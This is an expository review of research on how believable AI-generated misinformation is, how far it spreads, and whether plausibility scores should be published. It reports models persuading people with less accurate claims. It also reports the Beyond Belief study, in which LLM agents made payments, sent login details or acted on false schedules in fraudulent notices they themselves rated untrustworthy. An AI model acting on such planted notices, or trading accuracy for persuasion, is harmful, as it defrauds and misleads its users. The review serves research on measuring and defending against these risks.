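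### Believability and the spread of real posts

Studies of real posts disagree about whether more believable falsehoods spread further. In *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) used ratings from Birdwatch, Twitter's system for letting users add notes to misleading posts. Posts that Birdwatch users considered easy to believe spread more widely.

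*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) found the opposite in 82,076 posts from the same platform, by then called X. Posts with medium or high believability got fewer likes and views than those with low believability, and posts with medium believability also got fewer reposts.

The studies may conflict because they used different scorers. In the later study, the language model Gemma 3 rated believability after being told that every post was misleading. This could have made it underestimate how believable the posts seemed to people who didn't know that. Three people who checked its ratings mostly agreed with them, but they compared posts from opposite ends of the scale, which are the easiest to rank. The platform also changed between the studies, and neither was an experiment, so the question remains open.

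Drolsbach and colleagues also compared 6,024 AI-generated posts with the rest. Gemma 3 gave 77% of the AI-generated posts the lowest believability rating, compared with 62% of the others. But after adjusting for content and account characteristics, the researchers found that the AI-generated posts got about 16% more reposts. These posts were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, and people may share an amusing fake without believing it. Only 13% of the AI-generated posts had no picture, video or animation, so the result may not apply to text. The study included only posts with a user-written note that other users had found helpful, so it missed falsehoods that nobody noticed.

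### Credibility and persuasion

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement with the main claims of six propaganda articles. The claims ranged from matters of opinion to factual statements, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In a December 2021 survey, 8,221 Americans gave their views on some topics without reading anything and on others after reading an article.

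| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles matched or beat the originals on the credibility questions but persuaded slightly fewer people. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not contain the intended claim, and without them the difference in persuasion was not statistically significant. An article can therefore seem trustworthy without containing the claim it was meant to support.

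38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it raised agreement with its claims by 23 percentage points. Some readers may have accepted claims from articles they didn't trust, but these averages don't show whether the readers who changed their minds trusted the articles.

An experiment on warnings gives clearer evidence that people can trust AI-generated information less and still be influenced by it. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the effect of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. Debunking the article's content did reduce that effect.

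Seeing a claim repeatedly can affect what people think others believe. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, showed 1,200 people posts from two disinformation campaigns. Compared with a control group, those who saw AI-paraphrased versions of the same message thought slightly more people agreed with the campaign's broad narrative. Overall, they were not significantly more likely to believe it themselves or to share the posts.

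### Persuasive conversations and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied attitudes on a much larger scale, asking 76,977 British adults for their views on political issues across three experiments. Most participants also discussed an issue with a language model told to persuade them. The researchers tested 19 models and used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, that model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

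Most claims (81%) were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models using replies chosen by a reward model, compared with ordinary replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
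| Open models trained on persuasive conversations, compared with no such training | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Llama told to fabricate information, compared with Llama told to use facts | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

The last row suggests that falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and once the researchers accounted for that number, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive. But the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

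The researchers estimated that the most persuasive set-ups made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

A month after one of the experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on people's attitudes remained, but the follow-up didn't measure whether they still believed particular false claims. Participants also didn't rate how plausible the claims were, so we can't tell whether such ratings would have predicted persuasion. A plausibility score for a single text would probably miss part of the effect, because conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

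### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its more active earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics.

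The test with American readers described earlier used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. The site's credibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.012 between the periods. Judging by the reported p-value, a true difference of more than about 0.05 is unlikely. Articles from both periods were persuasive.

A plausibility score would have barely changed, even though the operation was producing far more material. However, the study didn't measure how many people read the extra articles. The site also changed its sources when it adopted AI, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes they couldn't see.

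The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real news outlet. Its most successful falsehoods were carefully crafted stories, including one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated that story, including members of the US Congress. Scoring the rewritten articles one at a time would not capture how they helped such stories look credible.

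### Models that act on notices they rate untrustworthy

Language models increasingly read messages and act on them for their users. *Beyond Belief* tested whether a model's credibility ratings predict its actions. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 sought login details or payments, and 117 gave false information about matters such as schedules and locations.

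Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model's tool call included all the details needed to cause the harm. They also ran the test without the rating question.

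| Model | Harmful actions, all notices | Harmful actions, notices the model rated 1 to 3 | Harmful actions without the rating question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 63% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% |

The models acted on 27–99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Still, for four of the models, each extra point of rated credibility multiplied the odds of a harmful action by between 2.3 and 16.9.

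Differences between the two kinds of notice may explain much of that relationship. Gemini refused every request for login details or payments, but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and similar matters, even though it rated them only 1.70 on average. The other four models acted on 93–99% of these notices, which left few refusals for the ratings to predict.

Adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered their average credibility rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. In another test, instead of requesting a specific action, users forwarded the notice and let the model decide what to do. This reduced harmful actions to 54% of their previous level, but useful actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. The models seem to have responded more to the user's request than to the notice's credibility.

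Recklessness may not fully explain these results. A model couldn't check whether a schedule was false, and a user's explicit request might suggest that the user already trusted the notice. The study also counted an action as harmful even if the model warned the user about it. Still, a warning may come too late if the model has already sent the payment.

### When measuring credibility changes behaviour

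Removing the plausibility rating question increased harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for notices seeking login details or payments. The question probably reduced harmful actions partly because the rating stayed in the conversation and influenced the model's next response. Consistent with this, reminding models of their ratings before they acted reduced harmful actions by a further 16 points.

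A test that always asks the model for a plausibility rating before it acts will therefore tend to underestimate the risk from an assistant that isn't asked for a rating. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the rating and the action in separate conversations, provided the model keeps no memory between them.

Answering one question can also change how people answer another. Reminders about accuracy change what people say they would share, and *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* describes an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which people were worse at telling truth from falsehood when asked about both accuracy and sharing. The correlation of 0.162 in the COVID-19 study may therefore not hold when people decide what to share without rating it first. With people, researchers can avoid this problem by having one group rate the statements and another decide what to share,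 then comparing the averages for each statement.

A model that rates credibility more accurately also doesn't necessarily act more safely. In *Beyond Belief*, a short warning about fraud helped all five models distinguish false notices from genuine ones in their ratings, but Qwen's rate of harmful actions fell only from 99% to 97%. Gemini's fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%.

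### How much more plausible falsehoods matter

The number of people who believe a falsehood is the number it reaches multiplied by the share who believe it. If a false notice reaches 1,000 people and 30% believe it, making it plausible enough that 40% believe it would add 100 believers, while showing the original notice to another 1,000 people would add 300 at the same rate of belief.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that reach matters more than plausibility and that AI does little to increase reach. People who want misinformation can already find plenty, and a small, very active group consumes most of it. Attention is limited, so producing more falsehoods need not mean people see more of them. Reaching people also costs more than writing the text.

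They also doubt that better quality would matter much. Image-editing software has long made convincing fakes possible, but many producers of misinformation don't use it, perhaps because a polished post would look less authentic. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often than misinformation. The authors therefore estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit. They note that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Simon and Altay make a similar case in *Generative AI and elections*.

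Some later evidence supports them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) found no substantial relationship between Americans' use of social media and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This second finding is indirect evidence because it concerns social media use in general, not exposure to AI-generated falsehoods.

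Other findings point to gaps in the argument. DC Weekly's increased output suggests that production costs had been limiting at least one propagandist, but it doesn't show that the site's audience grew. The yacht story shows that a falsehood can reach influential people without changing the overall balance between misinformation and reliable news. The AI-generated posts on X spread further than other misleading posts, but they may have replaced other misinformation rather than added to the total.

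In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots could build relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that conversations with chatbots can change political attitudes, but the participants were paid, and the researchers question how many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. Getting people's attention would still be a problem for a propagandist with a new chatbot, but less of a problem for one who could influence a chatbot that people already use.

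The argument about limited attention applies even less to AI assistants that process every incoming message, because they may act on a false notice that a person might ignore. Making the notice less plausible may not help much either, since the models in *Beyond Belief* often acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy.

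## Publishing plausibility measures without helping deceivers

Suppose someone has written five false notices about the Ostley library, and a program ranks them by how believable residents would find them. The council's press officer can use the ranking to decide which notice to correct first, and the writer can use it to decide which to send. A program that predicts more accurately what readers will believe is more useful to both of them.

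The two uses can partly cancel out. If fact-checkers start with the highest-scoring items, a deceiver who sends the highest-scoring version of a falsehood also moves it up their queue. Suppose 5% of items are false, and scores for true and false items follow equally wide bell curves, with false items one standard deviation lower on average. An average falsehood would land in the bottom fifth of the queue, but the highest-scoring of 100 versions would typically land in the top 6% or so. Fact-checkers who checked the top tenth would usually reach it. The deceiver could avoid this by sending a less plausible version, but fewer readers would then believe it. This protection only works where someone checks items in order of score, which nobody does for private messages.

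### What researchers can release

A plausibility measure has several parts, and each carries a different risk.

| Part | What other researchers gain | What a deceiver gains |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (question, scale and formula) | They can interpret and compare scores | Little, beyond knowing what the measure rewards |
| Scorer (a trained program or a judge model's instructions) | They can score new texts and look for biases | Automatic selection from any number of texts |
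| Test statements with their scores | They can repeat the study and train detectors | A fixed supply of falsehoods, already ranked |
| Generation procedure | They can repeat the study on new topics | An unlimited supply of falsehoods on new topics |

Publishing the scorer and the generation procedure together is riskier than publishing either alone, because someone could use them to write and select falsehoods automatically. Language models that can write false notices are already widely available, so a good scorer may be the part a deceiver lacks. But anyone can ask a language model how believable a text seems, so withholding a judge model's instructions gives little protection unless researchers have fitted the judge to real readers' ratings.

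Test statements can also harm people who never took part in a study. In the invented articles that *VEX-Bench* collected, between 5% and 36% of the people named were real, depending on the model. A published article could make a false claim about one of them, and copies may circulate without the warning that the article came from an experiment. Using fictional people and organisations avoids this problem.

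### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI used a plausibility score in a decision about releasing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues explain that OpenAI first withheld the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version in February, the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million in August and the 1.5-billion in November.

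The credibility surveys by Kreps and McCain influenced the last two stages in opposite ways. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. It said this result and research on a news-writing model called Grover made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, OpenAI said it was "more inclined to release" the largest model because its credibility score in the second survey was only 0.19 points higher than that of the version already public.

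In August, OpenAI considered how credible the text was, and in November it considered how much credibility the new release would add, which is more relevant once a similar model is public. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can reach a large increase through a series of small steps. The credibility score rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, more than four times the increase in the final step.

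The average score may also have been the wrong measure. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the largest model differed from the 774-million-parameter version mainly in the quality of its best texts. A deceiver can generate many texts and use only the best one, so the difference in averages probably understated how much the release helped deceivers.

Credibility was only one of several considerations. OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse and many beneficial uses. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could not have kept the technology from a determined group for long.

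OpenAI also released its work in stages. In May, it published texts written by all four versions, which let other researchers train detectors while it still withheld the two largest models. In November, it published a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's texts, and acknowledged that people could use the detector to learn how to evade it. It had estimated in August that a detector in actual use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, so the published detector, though useful for research, was too inaccurate to use alone.

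Four outside research groups, including Kreps and McCain's at Cornell, studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. The standard agreement required a partner to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds. Such agreements let independent researchers test a model without a public release, but they give a company some control over research on its own product. A partner with embarrassing results would have to trust the company to apply the safety condition fairly.

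### What four research teams release

Four more recent teams have drawn the line in different places.

| Study | Public, or promised | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* | 280 claims from the main experiments, ratings, analysis code | Labelled collection of fact-checked claims, briefings on persuasion, generation prompts, 2,000 generated claims |
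| *Beyond Belief* | Protocol, scoring rubric, analysis code | False notices that ask the reader to act |
| *VEX-Bench* | Code, rubric, topics, judge instructions, sample generation prompts | Ethics statement promises release "in a controlled form" |
| Wan and colleagues | Prompts, and a link offered for data and code | Ethics statement plans controlled access to the data |

The playbook team restricts its materials because they could help someone build or train a model for deceptive persuasion. The team notes that the tactics are already widely used, but organising them in one place may make them easier to apply. Researchers can request the materials, and the team will consider their credentials, purpose and commitment to limiting misuse.

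This restriction also covers the briefing meant to protect readers. The 285 people in the two groups that learned about persuasion strategies read it, but a school that wanted to use it would have to request it. The restriction makes misuse take more work, but it doesn't keep the ideas secret, because the paper defines all 48 strategies and reports how common each one is, and the underlying claims come from a database that the team doesn't control.

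*Beyond Belief* restricts access to its notices to reduce misuse, and also uses fictional scenarios, placeholder details and links that don't work. The notices seem to be the riskiest texts in the study because each one asks for something, such as a payment or login details, whereas none of the 10,794 narratives generated earlier contained a concrete instruction. Other researchers can follow the public protocol with their own notices, which is a good test of whether the findings generalise. If their results differ, they will need the original notices to find out whether the wording is responsible.

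*VEX-Bench* justifies its more open approach by saying that it evaluates existing ways of generating misinformation and introduces no new ones. This is a reasonable argument for printing sample prompts that resemble published ones. But the benchmark also provides a new ranking of the methods by how much work their output would create for fact-checkers, so the playbook team's concern about organising known tactics applies here too.

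Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their work could be misused and plan to allow access only for research. Their paper also links to the data and code and describes the prompts for each step. Restricting the 4,800 false claims achieves less if others can follow the paper's new procedure to make more.

### Weighing openness against restriction

Publishing the definition of a plausibility score has few risks and large benefits, starting with replication. A single score can hide serious problems, and outsiders can find them only if they can see how researchers calculated it. For example, *VEX-Bench* published its formula and the components of its score, so readers can see that it appears to count refusals twice.

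Openness can also improve detectors. Solaiman and colleagues describe a disagreement between OpenAI and the researchers who built Grover. Grover could recognise its own texts and those of related models with 92% accuracy, so its developers argued that releasing large generators would help people defend against them. OpenAI replied that a release also makes misuse possible and that no defence is perfect.

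OpenAI's experiments weakened the argument for releasing the generator. A detector built on RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write text, did better than one built on a GPT-2 model of similar size. Detectors trained on the largest model's texts also worked well on texts from smaller models, but detectors trained on smaller models' texts did worse on texts from larger models. Researchers building detectors therefore needed texts from the strongest model, which OpenAI could supply without releasing the model. These detectors were meant to recognize machine-written text, and training one to recognize false statements would also require reliable labels for truth.

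The main argument for restriction is that a deceiver can use a scorer to search easily through many texts. How strong this argument is depends on how well the scorer predicts readers' judgments. The table applies the selection formula to a deceiver who picks the best of 100 false texts, and to a fact-checker who examines the top tenth of a set of falsehoods. The last two columns show how plausible readers would find the chosen texts, in standard deviations above the average falsehood.

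| Correlation between scorer and readers | Deceiver's best of 100 | Fact-checker's top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 2.01 | 1.40 |

The first row uses the correlation measured for the judge in *Beyond Belief*. A judge that weak helps a deceiver only modestly and is of little use to a fact-checker. People who want to restrict a scorer because it is powerful, or publish it because it is useful, assume that it predicts readers' judgments well. For many current judge models, neither group has shown this.

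Searching through more texts can't easily make up for a weak scorer. If the bell curve held that far out, a deceiver using the scorer in the first row would need about four million texts to match the result they could get from 100 texts with the scorer in the second row. The most sensitive material may therefore be a large collection of false texts, each rated by many readers, because someone could use it to train a much better scorer. The playbook team's planned release poses little risk of this kind because the human participants rated only 80 claims. Each claim was rated about 187 times, which gives precise averages, but 80 claims provide very few examples for training.

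The argument that deceivers already use these tactics also has some support. Simulated readers rated real-world false claims as more believable than those generated with the playbook's help, so a deceiver might do better by copying existing claims. But ratings from simulated readers can't establish that publishing the generation prompts would be safe.

A reasonable policy would be to publish definitions and overall results by default, and to restrict access to generation procedures and any scorer that predicts readers' judgments well. Solaiman and colleagues found that restricted access required detailed negotiation of every agreement, and that each additional partner made a leak more likely. They suggest vetting researchers once for access to several models, as geneticists do for some shared data. They also warn that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power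 at too great a disadvantage.

### Protecting participants

People who take part in plausibility studies may continue to believe convincing falsehoods after the study ends. A university ethics board approved the playbook team's experiment with people. All participants gave informed consent, and at the end they learned whether each claim they had rated was true or false.

A debriefing at the end misses anyone who leaves early. In this experiment, 91 people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group. Most left while reading the briefing, before they rated any claims, so the harm was probably small. In a study where people tire of reading false articles and quit halfway through, many could leave without seeing the falsehoods corrected. Researchers can reduce this risk by correcting each claim soon after the participant rates it, but the corrections may affect later ratings.

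Warning participants beforehand can also make measurements less accurate. The *Beyond Belief* team told its annotators that the content might be misleading and didn't ask them to endorse or share it. Such a warning respects participants, but the experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that people who expect fake stories may become more suspicious of everything. A general warning before the study and a full debriefing afterwards is a sensible compromise, provided researchers report the warning's wording with their results.

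Researchers can avoid exposing outsiders to the texts by doing the rating themselves, as in *VEX-Bench*. This suits a rubric about how hard an article looks to check, but the researchers can't stand in for unsuspecting readers because they know that every article came from a misinformation benchmark.

The playbook team used only simulated readers to rate its 2,000 generated falsehoods, partly to spare people from reading them and partly because it wanted to study how machines judge machine-written claims. Even with 20 human readers per claim, the test would have required 40,000 readings of false claims for each briefing. The whole experiment with people involved 9,737 such readings.

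A much smaller test could still show whether the playbook makes falsehoods more believable to people. Having ten people read and rate each of 100 improved and 100 ordinary claims would require 2,000 readings. If individual ratings typically vary by 1.7 points and the claims' true averages by 0.5, the measured difference between the two groups of claims would typically be off by about 0.10 points. That is probably precise enough to detect an increase as large as the 0.26 points found with simulated readers. An ethics board would have to decide whether the answer justified showing people false claims 2,000 times, even with a full debriefing.
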